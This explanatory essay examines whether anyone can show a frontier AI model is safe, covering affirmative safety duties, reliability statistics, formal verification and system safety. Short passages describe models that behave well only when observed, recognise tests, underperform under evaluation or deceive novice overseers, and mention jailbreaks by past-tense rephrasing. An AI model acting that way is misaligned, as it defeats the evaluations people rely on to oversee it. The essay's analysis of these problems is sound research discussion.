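# Whether anyone can currently demonstrate that a frontier AI model is safe

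## What it would mean to demonstrate safety, and why critics say nobody can

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train these models on enormous amounts of text, computer code and other data. A single model can write software, answer questions about biology, hold a conversation and carry out tasks on a computer. Many people have proposed an affirmative safety duty, which would require a developer to show that such a model is safe before building or releasing it. The main practical objection, called the feasibility objection, is that no developer can meet this duty with present methods. If so, a law imposing the duty would create a de facto moratorium, stopping developers from building or releasing these models without explicitly banning them.

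Demonstrating safety is difficult partly because developers do not decide what each part of a frontier model does, as an engineer does with a bridge. The model usually starts by learning to predict the next fragment of text, and it acquires a surprising range of abilities by doing this on a vast scale. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, point out that a dangerous ability can arise this way without the developer foreseeing or noticing it. They therefore define frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks) that *could* have abilities severe enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a chemical weapon. In 2023 they thought that the models then in use did not yet appear to have such abilities, but they saw no reliable way to predict which later ones would.

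Developers have two main ways to study the models they build. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. It may be a fixed set of scored questions, or it may be red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and try to make the model behave harmfully. Interpretability research examines a model's internal workings to learn why it behaves as it does. Those workings consist of billions or trillions of numbers adjusted during training. What the model has learned is spread across these numbers, so researchers have to piece together its reasoning from patterns.

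### Who loses when the evidence is silent

Under the more familiar kind of rule, a developer may release a model unless a regulator or an outside tester shows that it is dangerous. Under an affirmative safety duty, the developer must first show that the risks are acceptable. If a conclusive test existed, the choice between these rules would mostly affect who pays for the testing. When tests are poor, the choice matters much more, because a model that nobody can show to be either safe or dangerous may be released under the familiar rule but not under the affirmative duty.

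*Reframing the burden of proof* (Akash, 2023), posted on the online forum LessWrong and also published as *Shifting the burden of proof*, was an early argument that developers should have to show a model is safe before releasing it. It opposed letting a company release a model just because outside evaluators had found nothing wrong with it. Akash thought the possible losses, up to the destruction of humanity, were far larger than the gain from having safe AI a few years or decades sooner. Akash also argued that tests might never become good enough to catch every danger, especially if a model had an incentive to hide what it was doing. Developers would also have more money, expertise and access than any independent auditor, which was a reason to make them do the work. The essay based its approach on the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires a drug company to do the research and wait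 for approval before selling a drug.

Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, are more doubtful about that model. They study approval regulation, which requires a minimum of experiments and makes a government licence depend on them, and see several reasons to think a simplistic version would suit frontier AI badly.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) contrasts the usual practice in high-risk industries with responsible scaling policies, the voluntary documents in which AI companies describe how they will test for dangerous abilities and manage the risks as their models grow. In Miotti's reading, these policies reverse that practice by presuming that a model is safe until an evaluator shows otherwise.

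### What a developer would have to produce

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest early version of the proposal. Regulators would list harms and set an acceptable level of risk for each, and the developer would have to make a proactive case that its activities keep every risk below the threshold. The paper lists eight harms, with thresholds meant only as illustrations. The threshold is 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons, major cyberattacks and widespread loss of human control. It is 1 in 10,000 for AI-driven misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock.

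Even as illustrations, the table's probabilities are incomplete because they have no unit. A risk of 1 in 100,000 could be per year, per model, or over all time. The nuclear industry, which supplies the analogy, specifies the unit. Wasil and colleagues report that a reactor design must show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. Such figures are easy to misstate. Miotti describes the American safety goal as a less than 0.1% chance that a reactor raises cancer risks for nearby residents. *Affirmative safety* explains in a footnote that the 0.1% in the regulator's goal for deaths from reactor accidents is a fraction of certain other risks that people already face, which is a different quantity.

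Wasil and colleagues are more concrete about the evidence. They would have regulators look at a model's behaviour, internals and development, as well as the developer's organisation.

Behavioural evidence comes from a model's outputs, and it is stronger when the model has been tested on more inputs and more varied ones. One suggested test is a "sandwiching" experiment, which places the AI system between a novice and an expert. The novice gives feedback while the system learns a task, and the expert then checks whether it has learned the task or only how to produce answers that look right to a novice. If it has learned only to produce such answers, the training method has failed to prevent deception, and a developer should not rely on that method for models whose work no human can check.

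The paper proposes a harder test for evidence about a model's internals, which it calls cognitive evidence. Researchers would prepare 100 models that behave identically on a chosen set of inputs. An unknown number of them would follow instructions only when they seemed to be under observation. The developer would have to identify these by examining the models' internals, since their outputs on those inputs would be the same, and would have to do so repeatedly in different settings. A developer that passed would have some grounds for trusting its tools on a real model.

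Developmental evidence would come from how a model is made, ideally as a mathematical proof that the method keeps the model's behaviour within stated bounds. Regulators could also ask the organisation to prove that it is secure against theft, has a sound safety culture and can respond to emergencies.

Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that little of this existed in 2024. They knew of no finding from mechanistic interpretability, the detailed study of a model's internal activity, that could meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety. They found few formal guarantees of safety properties for frontier systems, and no known way to guarantee that a powerful model reports its beliefs accurately. They also don't offer a procedure for turning a successful sandwiching experiment, or any other item on their list, into a figure such as 1 in 100,000.

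Other industries use a safety case to connect evidence of this kind to a conclusion. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A small invented example shows the parts of a safety case. A public library puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about opening hours and events.

- **Claim:** the chatbot will not give a borrower's home address to a visitor to the website.
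- **Argument:** the chatbot can only give out an address that has reached it. The addresses sit in the borrower database, the chatbot has no connection to that database, and nobody used borrower records to train it.
- **Evidence:** the network settings, the list of training files, and the notes of a tester who spent two weeks trying to extract an address and failed.

The network settings and the training list provide most of the evidence here. The tester's failure adds a little, but would prove almost nothing on its own. The argument also holds only for the current setup. If the library later connects the chatbot to the database so that people can renew books, the argument fails, even though the tester's notes are unchanged.

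The library's case is an inability argument, which holds that the system is safe because it cannot cause the harm. If a model can cause the harm, its developer needs a safeguard argument, which holds that the protections around the model prevent it. Both arguments are much harder to make for a frontier model. Any knowledge of pathogens or software flaws is already inside the model, so the developer cannot make it safe by leaving a cable unplugged. The developer must establish from the model's behaviour what it can do, and show that the protections will hold against people who have not yet tried to break them.

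### The objection, step by step

A commenter on the LessWrong post raised the feasibility objection almost immediately, saying that anyone who wanted AI development banned should say so. The original poster replied that requiring developers to show beyond a reasonable doubt that their models are safe seemed quite different from a ban, but acknowledged that the post might have been imprecise and asked for an explanation.

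The commenter argued that a duty to prove safety makes sense when people already know that some types of model are safe and want developers to stick to those. Nobody has that knowledge about AI, the commenter said, and nobody can say what a proof of safety would look like. The commenter saw three likely outcomes. The duty would be a full ban if it were enforced as written. Alternatively, developers would have to satisfy a government bureau with a six-thousand-page "proof" that only large companies with compliance departments could produce. Or the law would accept proof of something narrow, such as that a model never outputs a racial slur, which has little bearing on whether the model is safe.

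Laid out in steps, the objection runs:

1. An affirmative safety duty forbids a developer to build or release a frontier model until it has shown X, where X is some statement that the model's risks are acceptable.
2. With present methods, no developer can show X for a frontier model.
3. If the law forbids an activity until somebody shows X, and nobody can show X, the activity stops.
4. The duty therefore stops the building or release of frontier models.

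The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The third premise is almost self-evident, provided officials enforce the rule as written. If they don't, they may accept a mass of paperwork or something easier than X (the commenter's second and third outcomes) and let development continue without anyone having shown much.

Most of the dispute is therefore about the second premise, and supporters of the duty have conceded much of it. Miotti lists things a company might have to show, such as that breaking the model's protections would cost an attacker more than $100,000, but adds that in practice AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". *Shifting the burden of proof* admits in a note that there were no concrete answers yet about what evidence would suffice, and proposes erring on the side of caution until companies have developed the tests. These admissions carry some weight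 because supporters have no obvious motive to understate what a developer can show, but they are two or three years old.

### The state of the science

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent and much broader assessment. It reviews evidence published before December 2025 and was written with guidance from over 100 experts. Its conclusion is close to the second premise, in that computer scientists cannot yet provide "robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, whereas mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds.

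Bengio and colleagues say that results from tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in the world, a problem they call an "evaluation gap". Some tests do not measure the ability they are supposed to, for example because a model can find the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. Others measure it well enough but miss what happens in use. In one study, language models adjusted to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as the originals on standard tests. Testers also cannot anticipate every way of wording a request. Rephrasing a harmful question in the past tense has been enough to get around a model's safety training.

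A further problem, peculiar to AI, is that models can behave differently when they are being tested. Experiments have found models performing worse under evaluation than elsewhere, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. This evaluation awareness can make test behaviour unrepresentative, and better or longer tests of the same kind will not necessarily solve the problem.

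Interpretability might help here, since it does not depend on taking the model's behaviour at face value. But Bengio and colleagues find that researchers often cannot yet trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. The available techniques rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

Evaluations are still useful, because a test in which a model does something dangerous establishes that it can. But Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not imply that the risk is low, and statistical limits also make it hard to rule out very rare failures by testing alone. Present methods are therefore better suited to a regulator who has to show that a model is dangerous than to a developer who has to show that it is safe.

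### Three things the objection leaves open

These points count against some versions of X far more than others. Whether the second premise is true depends on what the developer must show, for which harms, and how strong the evidence must be.

A well-funded developer can now meet a duty to take reasonable care in finding out whether a model gives a beginner more help with one known pathogen than an ordinary search engine does. It can do this by running a competent experiment and reporting the result honestly. But nobody can meet a duty to show that the chance of any of the eight harms in *Affirmative safety* is below its threshold, and nobody seems to claim otherwise.

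Most serious proposals fall somewhere between these extremes, and whether a developer can meet one depends on the standard it sets, the harms it covers and what the developer must show. A standard of reasonable care requires the developer to have acted sensibly, while reasonable assurance requires its confidence to be justified. A numerical bound requires it to defend a number that present methods do not supply. If the harms include misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, the developer has to produce evidence about a system that may recognise when it is being tested. What the developer must show can range from the absence of a dangerous ability to the existence of a plan. California's SB 53, for example, sets transparency requirements on safety frameworks and incident reporting, and a company can publish a framework without having demonstrated that anything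 is safe.

As the LessWrong commenter saw, relaxing the settings can make a duty feasible by making it trivial. A defender therefore has to find a version of X that developers can show and that is still worth showing.

Defenders of the duty have four replies. Some accept that it would cause a halt and say that is its purpose, at least until somebody learns how to show safety. Others expect the duty to drive safety research, as technology-forcing rules do by setting requirements that industry must develop new technology to meet. A third, more modest reply is to limit the duty to specific harms. The fourth is to require the developer to show only that a model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible, is acceptably small.

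## Flight software and the limits of proof by testing

Aviation regulators have set numerical safety targets for aircraft systems for more than forty years. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers, classifies a failure as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a failure must be "extremely improbable", which means an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. Two papers from 1993 showed that testing cannot establish a probability that low for software.

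The requirement is less extreme than it looks. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives it from a target of less than one accident in 10 million hours. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed only a hundredth of that rate, or less than one in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that if one system just met the requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

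Engineers can measure how quickly a mechanical part wears out and make it stronger than it needs to be. Software does not wear out, but its faults are there from the first day, and each one matters only when a particular combination of inputs triggers it. Testers can load a beam well beyond normal to gain confidence that it will hold under ordinary conditions, but Littlewood and Strigini write that software usually has no equivalent of that load. Testers are left with running the program for a long time and counting the failures.

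### What a clean run of tests can show

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failure. If the chance of failure on each trial is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The tester wants to know how large p could be without making the clean run a surprise, and by convention treats anything with less than a 5% chance as a surprise. The limit is therefore the value of p at which

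(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

To get 3/n down to one in a billion per hour, the tester needs three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand machines. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

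In the other 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli get a larger number from a different calculation. They use a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a tester should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

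Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the program. After t hours without a failure, this observer should give even odds that the program will run for another t hours without failing. To give even odds on a billion more hours, the observer must therefore have already seen a billion hours without a failure. Someone who wants even odds on a million hours but will test for only a thousand essentially has to believe before testing starts that the program will run for a million.

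Fixing faults as they turn up does not solve this problem. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent errors early, and those that remain can cause errors extremely rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free hours from before the repair become weaker evidence of reliability.

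### The same sum for an AI model

If a developer gives a model 10,000 test prompts and finds no harmful answers, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At a billion uses a day, that rate would produce 300,000 harmful answers a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the developer cannot establish that from this test.

| Clean test prompts | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day this would allow at a billion uses |
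|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

The number of trials needed is less of an obstacle for AI models than for aircraft, because a developer can run thousands of identical copies of a model at once. Three billion prompts is only three days of use at this scale. But if each failure could be a catastrophe, one a day is too many. To show that fewer than one failure is likely in ten years, the developer would need thirty years' worth of use without a failure.

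Someone also has to check the answers. Butler and Finelli observe that checking whether a program's output is correct often takes longer than producing it. Nobody can read three billion answers, so another AI model would have to check most of them. If that model missed a random half of the harmful answers, the upper bound on how often they occur would double, and if it always missed one kind of harmful answer, the test would put no bound on how often that kind occurs.

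### Four assumptions that break down

Even these figures are a best case, because the 3/n rule assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program is reliable only in a particular environment. The same operating system may fail much more often at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to predict its reliability at one site from results at another. A developer can draw test prompts from past conversations, but people will use a more capable model for different things. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations itself. Similarly, a self-driving car's test mileage may no longer predict its safety once other drivers get used to the car and drive more aggressively around it.

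The trials also have to be independent. If a team produces 10,000 prompts by rewording fifty scenarios, they may provide little more evidence than fifty prompts would, and the bound is then closer to 6% than to 0.03%. Butler and Finelli's calculation further assumes that the chance of failure per input stays constant. If it changes during a flight, they say, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, which takes even more testing. The chance of failure also changes as an AI agent works through a long task, since each step depends on what the agent has already done.

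A flight computer has to cope with bad weather and pilots' mistakes, but the calculation does not account for people searching for the one input that will bring the aircraft down. Some users of a public model do search for prompts that defeat its protections. If one prompt in a billion does so, random testing will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and share it with others. The average failure rate is then a poor measure of the danger. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that users got around ChatGPT's protections within a day of its release, after testers had examined it in detail for several months.

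Evaluation awareness undermines the remaining assumption, that the system behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, three billion tests that it recognises would not show how it behaves the rest of the time.

### How regulators certified aircraft anyway

Butler and Finelli thought their result left engineers in "a terrible bind". Engineers could either lower the requirement to a level that tests can reach or give up trying to show by experiment that it had been met. Regulators in effect chose the second option for software. Littlewood and Strigini note that the one-in-a-billion figure for civil airliners excluded software faults.

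The FAA relies heavily on rules about design. A manufacturer must assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and show that the failure would not be catastrophic. Manufacturers do this by combining techniques such as backup systems, physical separation so that one failure does not cause another, warnings to the crew, and safety margins. For complex electronics and software, the FAA also looks at how engineers write the requirements, turn them into a design, and check each stage. Calculated probabilities only supplement engineering judgment. Meeting the numerical guideline provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" that a design complies.

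The FAA exempts certain evacuation equipment from the general rule and requires particular design features or specific reliability tests instead. Passengers may have to evacuate an aircraft in so many different circumstances that nobody can work out the probability of the failures that matter. The FAA says it has not been able to define scenarios in which a manufacturer could show that this equipment meets the rule.

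These substitutes have their own weaknesses. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if a development process has succeeded in all n attempts, an observer who knew nothing about it beforehand should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next product falls short.

Backups are also less useful for software than for hardware. If three programs each fail on one input in a million, and they fail independently, at least two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli report, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence predicts. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Dalrymple and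 colleagues suggest that a developer might multiply small failure rates in the same way by having several different models screen for malicious prompts. This works only if the models fail independently, and there is an obvious reason to expect models trained on much the same data to miss the same prompts.

Engineers have found some ways around the 1993 limits. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) shows that they can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes pairing a complex program with a much simpler one that handles only the critical functions and may be free of faults. An assessor can then calculate confidence in the whole system with simple arithmetic. The method suits machines whose dangerous states are easy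 to recognise, such as excess pressure in a boiler. It is less clear what the simple program would look for in a language model's answers.

If X meant a tested rate of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the feasibility objection's second premise was true of flight software. No manufacturer could show that rate, yet aircraft that depend on software fly every day because regulators accepted a different X. AI regulators could do the same, but they would lack some of the evidence that reassures aviation regulators. Littlewood and Strigini say that engineers gain trust in a design by keeping it simple and changing little from one version to the next. A frontier model is not simple, and it may have abilities that its predecessor lacked and its developer did not foresee. Nor can anyone reliably separate a model's knowledge of chemistry from the rest of the model, as engineers can separate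 two hydraulic lines by running them through different parts of an aircraft.

Long service can make up for some of the limits of testing, but it comes too late for a duty that applies before release. Bell's experience of running its telephone switches in the United States reportedly showed that they met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

### "You cannot prove a negative"

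Some negatives can be proved, even when they cover infinitely many cases. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in 1995, showed that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company's model Claude produced the first complete computer-checked version in 11 days. A common shortcut to the feasibility objection, that nobody can prove a model will never cause harm because nobody can prove a negative, therefore rests on a false general claim.

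Formal verification does the same for software. Engineers write a specification, a mathematical description of what a program must do, and prove that the program meets it for every permitted input. An early example is seL4, a kernel (the central part of an operating system) whose developers completed the proof in 2009. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists it among the field's most notable results. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the kernel's 8,700 lines of code required 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work.

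AI has greatly reduced the work such proofs require. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on a project with a company called Theorem. The project took a few weeks and began with fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any crash it. However long a fuzz test runs, it can only sample the possible inputs. Claude replaced the sampling with proofs for 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that each proof shows the test program will finish normally, without a crash or memory error, on every input under 64 megabytes.

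A proof checker, a small and separate program, goes through each step of Claude's proof and rejects it if it is invalid, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning to accept the result. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs would be one of the best uses of language models, because the checker would reject any nonsense they produced.

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but said that there were no such problems yet. There are some now, but, as they also warned, a proof covers a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the real product may differ. Claude's proofs assume a particular model of a processor and of the Linux operating system, and they do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of how one company presented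 its verified software, describes a formally verified cryptographic library that produced wrong outputs because of a bug in an underlying layer. The company attributed the bug to that layer and not to the library, which Symbolic Software called technically accurate but misleading to users.

### Why the proofs do not yet cover a model's conduct

A trained model is an exact mathematical object, so people can state theorems about it and try to prove them, but it is hard to find a theorem that would amount to safety. It is easy to state mathematically that a program finishes without crashing, but stating that a model never gives serious help to somebody making a chemical weapon would require a formal definition of serious help. Dalrymple and colleagues say that existing theories of harm and causation might supply such definitions, but that neither concept is easy to formalise in general.

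Even with a definition, the proof would need a description of the world outside the computer. The same paragraph about viruses could help a student pass an exam or help an attacker get past an obstacle, depending on who reads it, what equipment they have and what they already know. For the software libraries, the proof had to describe a processor and an operating system, which engineers had designed and documented. Nobody has a comparable description of a model's users and what they might do with its answers.

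A developer could avoid both problems by proving something narrower, such as that a filter always blocks a particular sentence, but a user could then ask for a paraphrase, which the proof wouldn't cover. This is the LessWrong commenter's third outcome, in which a proof satisfies the law but has little bearing on safety.

Proofs are more useful for the ordinary software around a model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes formal verification among the kinds of evidence a developer can use, for example to show that containment holds, as long as the verified description matches the system as built. In the library chatbot example, the developer might prove that the chatbot's software cannot read the borrower database. This proof would hold even if nobody understood the model, but it would not cover harm that a model does simply by answering a question.

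### Guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want to close this gap by developing AI systems that come with mathematical guarantees about their effects on the world. Dalrymple and colleagues call this family of approaches guaranteed-safe AI, and count a 2023 proposal by two of their co-authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, among its central examples. They would put the burden of demonstrating safety on developers above certain levels of risk or capability.

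The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification says which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and others can check this evidence. It may be a proof that nothing can go wrong, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing power.

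A system that controls traffic lights shows how the parts would fit together. The world model would cover the lamps, the timing of the signals and the speed of approaching cars. The specification might be that two crossing roads never have a green light within three seconds of each other. The verifier would have to show that no decision by the AI can break this rule. This might be fairly easy, however complicated the AI, if every decision had to pass through a small program that enforces the rule.

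For a general-purpose model, the world model would have to include every possible future effect that matters to the specification. Littlewood and Strigini's reservation about proofs is therefore a serious criticism of the whole approach, because a proof about an inaccurate world model may not apply to the real world. Dalrymple and colleagues try to address this by making the world model conservative, so that it includes more possible effects than will really occur wherever it is uncertain. This seems workable at a road junction. But if a world model had to allow for everything a stranger might do with a chemistry lesson, the verifier might have to reject the lesson.

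Making proofs easier to produce helps with only one of the three components. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs get easier, the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. They are discussing ordinary software, where somebody usually knows what the program is for.

Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as grounds for optimism. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The example supports their view that theory can achieve what trial and error cannot. It also shows that an industry may keep building for a long time before it has such a theory.

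### What undecidability rules out

A more mathematical form of the "negative" argument is based on undecidability. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to any question about what a program computes, provided the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. If "Is this program safe?" is such a question, no procedure can answer it correctly for all programs.

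People can still prove how a particular program will behave, because Turing's and Rice's theorems rule out only a general method that works for all programs. Anyone can prove that a program that only prints "hello" will stop, and seL4's developers proved far more about a real kernel.

The theorems apply even less directly to a single answer from an AI model. A model with fixed limits on the length of its prompts and answers has a finite number of possible prompts. Someone with unlimited time could check every one, given a precise definition of a bad answer and a fixed way of generating the answers. This is impossible in practice only because there are so many prompts. Undecidability becomes relevant when a model works as an agent that can write programs and run them with no limit on time or memory.

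The theorems do rule out a universal safety checker, a program that could correctly classify every AI system as safe or unsafe. An affirmative safety duty does not need one, because the developer has to supply the proof and a computer can routinely check a finished proof. The developer can also choose a design that makes a proof easier to find, as the seL4 team did. The regulator can refuse any system submitted without a proof, though it will then refuse some safe systems whose developers could not find one.

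## Flaw-finding models and whether a model can be called safe

A requirement to show that an AI system is safe needs a definition of the system. The system could be the model alone, or it could also include the surrounding software, the users and the safeguards against misuse. The definition matters a lot when the model can find security flaws in software, as current frontier models can.

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger run code on almost any server using the language. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit OpenAI funded. Google's Wiz security team independently found both flaws some weeks later, using OpenAI and Google models.

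The maintainers wanted to keep the flaws secret until a fix was ready. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work with them and with security companies to prepare protections. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) describes how the secret got out. Rumours appeared on social media, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. Then, according to the PHP Foundation, a company called Chainguard published the fix early, so attackers could study it while other PHP users were still waiting for it.

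Defenders feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before they could be fixed. Governments and companies around the world took websites offline (Scribner, *Black October*, 2026). Attackers did exploit the flaws, but mass attacks had not followed by late October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. In December, Irei still asked whether the episode had been a real emergency or an overreaction (*PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026).

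It is hard to tell from this episode whether GPT-5.6 Sol is safe. Maintainers need a description of a flaw to fix it, and criminals can use the same description to attack. Calif said it had used only generally available models and no special tools, so others might have done the same. But it also said that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. One flaw's history went back to an outside audit in 2024, after which the maintainers struggled to agree on a fix that would not break other software. A test before release could have shown that the model helps people find serious flaws, but not that a video would leak or that a repair would stall for months.

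### A model cannot tell who is asking

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a question about AI safety by looking at a model alone. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may contain only a reminder that a deadline is close and a request to click for details, and a colleague might send the same words. The harmful part is the web page or attachment, which the model never receives, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails altogether.

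Better safety training would not solve this, because the criminal does not need to get around the training. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true news stories, and a propagandist could add the misleading context afterwards. Similarly, an auditor and an attacker can give a model the same code and ask the same question about its flaws, and the attacker can easily claim to be an auditor.

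Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of harmful web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan for handling flaws found with AI. This plan is also a defence outside the model, since it lets a program's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

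They would also change the purpose of red-teaming. Somebody can always misuse a model, they say, so testers should find out what attackers will soon be able to do and warn the people who have to defend against it. Outsiders should lead this work, because a developer that builds the best possible hacking tool around its own model may discover a danger that no change to the model can remove, and so has a reason not to look. That incentive is a problem for an affirmative safety duty, which Akash wanted to place on developers because they have the most money and expertise. The duty would need a regulator who can tell when a developer hasn't tested hard enough.

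The argument has limits, some of which Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse to produce them. The argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and several other kinds of failure. In 2024 they also reported that openly released models added little risk in automated flaw-finding, and this supporting judgement needs another look. The PHP researchers' discovery shows how much a model can now help with that task, though it does not directly contradict the judgement because they used OpenAI and Google models.

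### What safety engineers mean by "safe"

Engineers held a similar view long before language models existed. In system safety, a discipline closely associated with the engineer Nancy Leveson, safety is a property of the whole system of machines, people and organisations, and an accident can happen even when every part works as specified. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Boeing, which argued to regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX. The subsystem worked differently in the new aircraft in important ways that pilots did not know about, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

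Kroll and colleagues see the same mistake in AI. A benchmark score or a test of resistance to attack describes one component of a system. Good results are necessary, they say, but do not establish safety on their own, even when a single foundation model performs most of the system's functions.

*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". To apply this definition, a developer has to specify the use and estimate the likelihood and severity of harm. Somebody also has to decide which risks are acceptable, which no experiment can settle. Habli wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to take part in that decision. An earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report* instead defined safety as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises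 this focus on outputs, but notes that the definition's own examples, such as use for nefarious purposes, already involve more than the model.

General-purpose models are hard to fit into Habli's definition because their developers often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose. Without one, it is hard to write specific safety requirements or collect evidence before people start using the model. A hospital that adopts the model knows what it will use it for, but usually has too little access to the model and its training data to estimate the likelihood of harm. The developer and the hospital each have part of the evidence, so a duty on the developer alone will not combine it.

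In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) name these two kinds of work. Downstream safety concerns a system in a specific setting, such as a self-driving car on certain roads in certain weather, while upstream safety concerns what a model might do in any setting, such as evade human control. Most safety research on frontier models is upstream.

### Dangers that travel with the model

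Developers have good reasons to work on safety upstream, in the model itself. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or the place where people use it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful.

A model can most clearly be called safe or unsafe in terms of its abilities. A model that cannot help anyone find software flaws is safe in that respect for every user, and its developer does not need to know who they are. If it can help, every product that contains the model has that ability. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that general-purpose models can threaten the public through their abilities, whatever their intended use, and that European law already recognises this.

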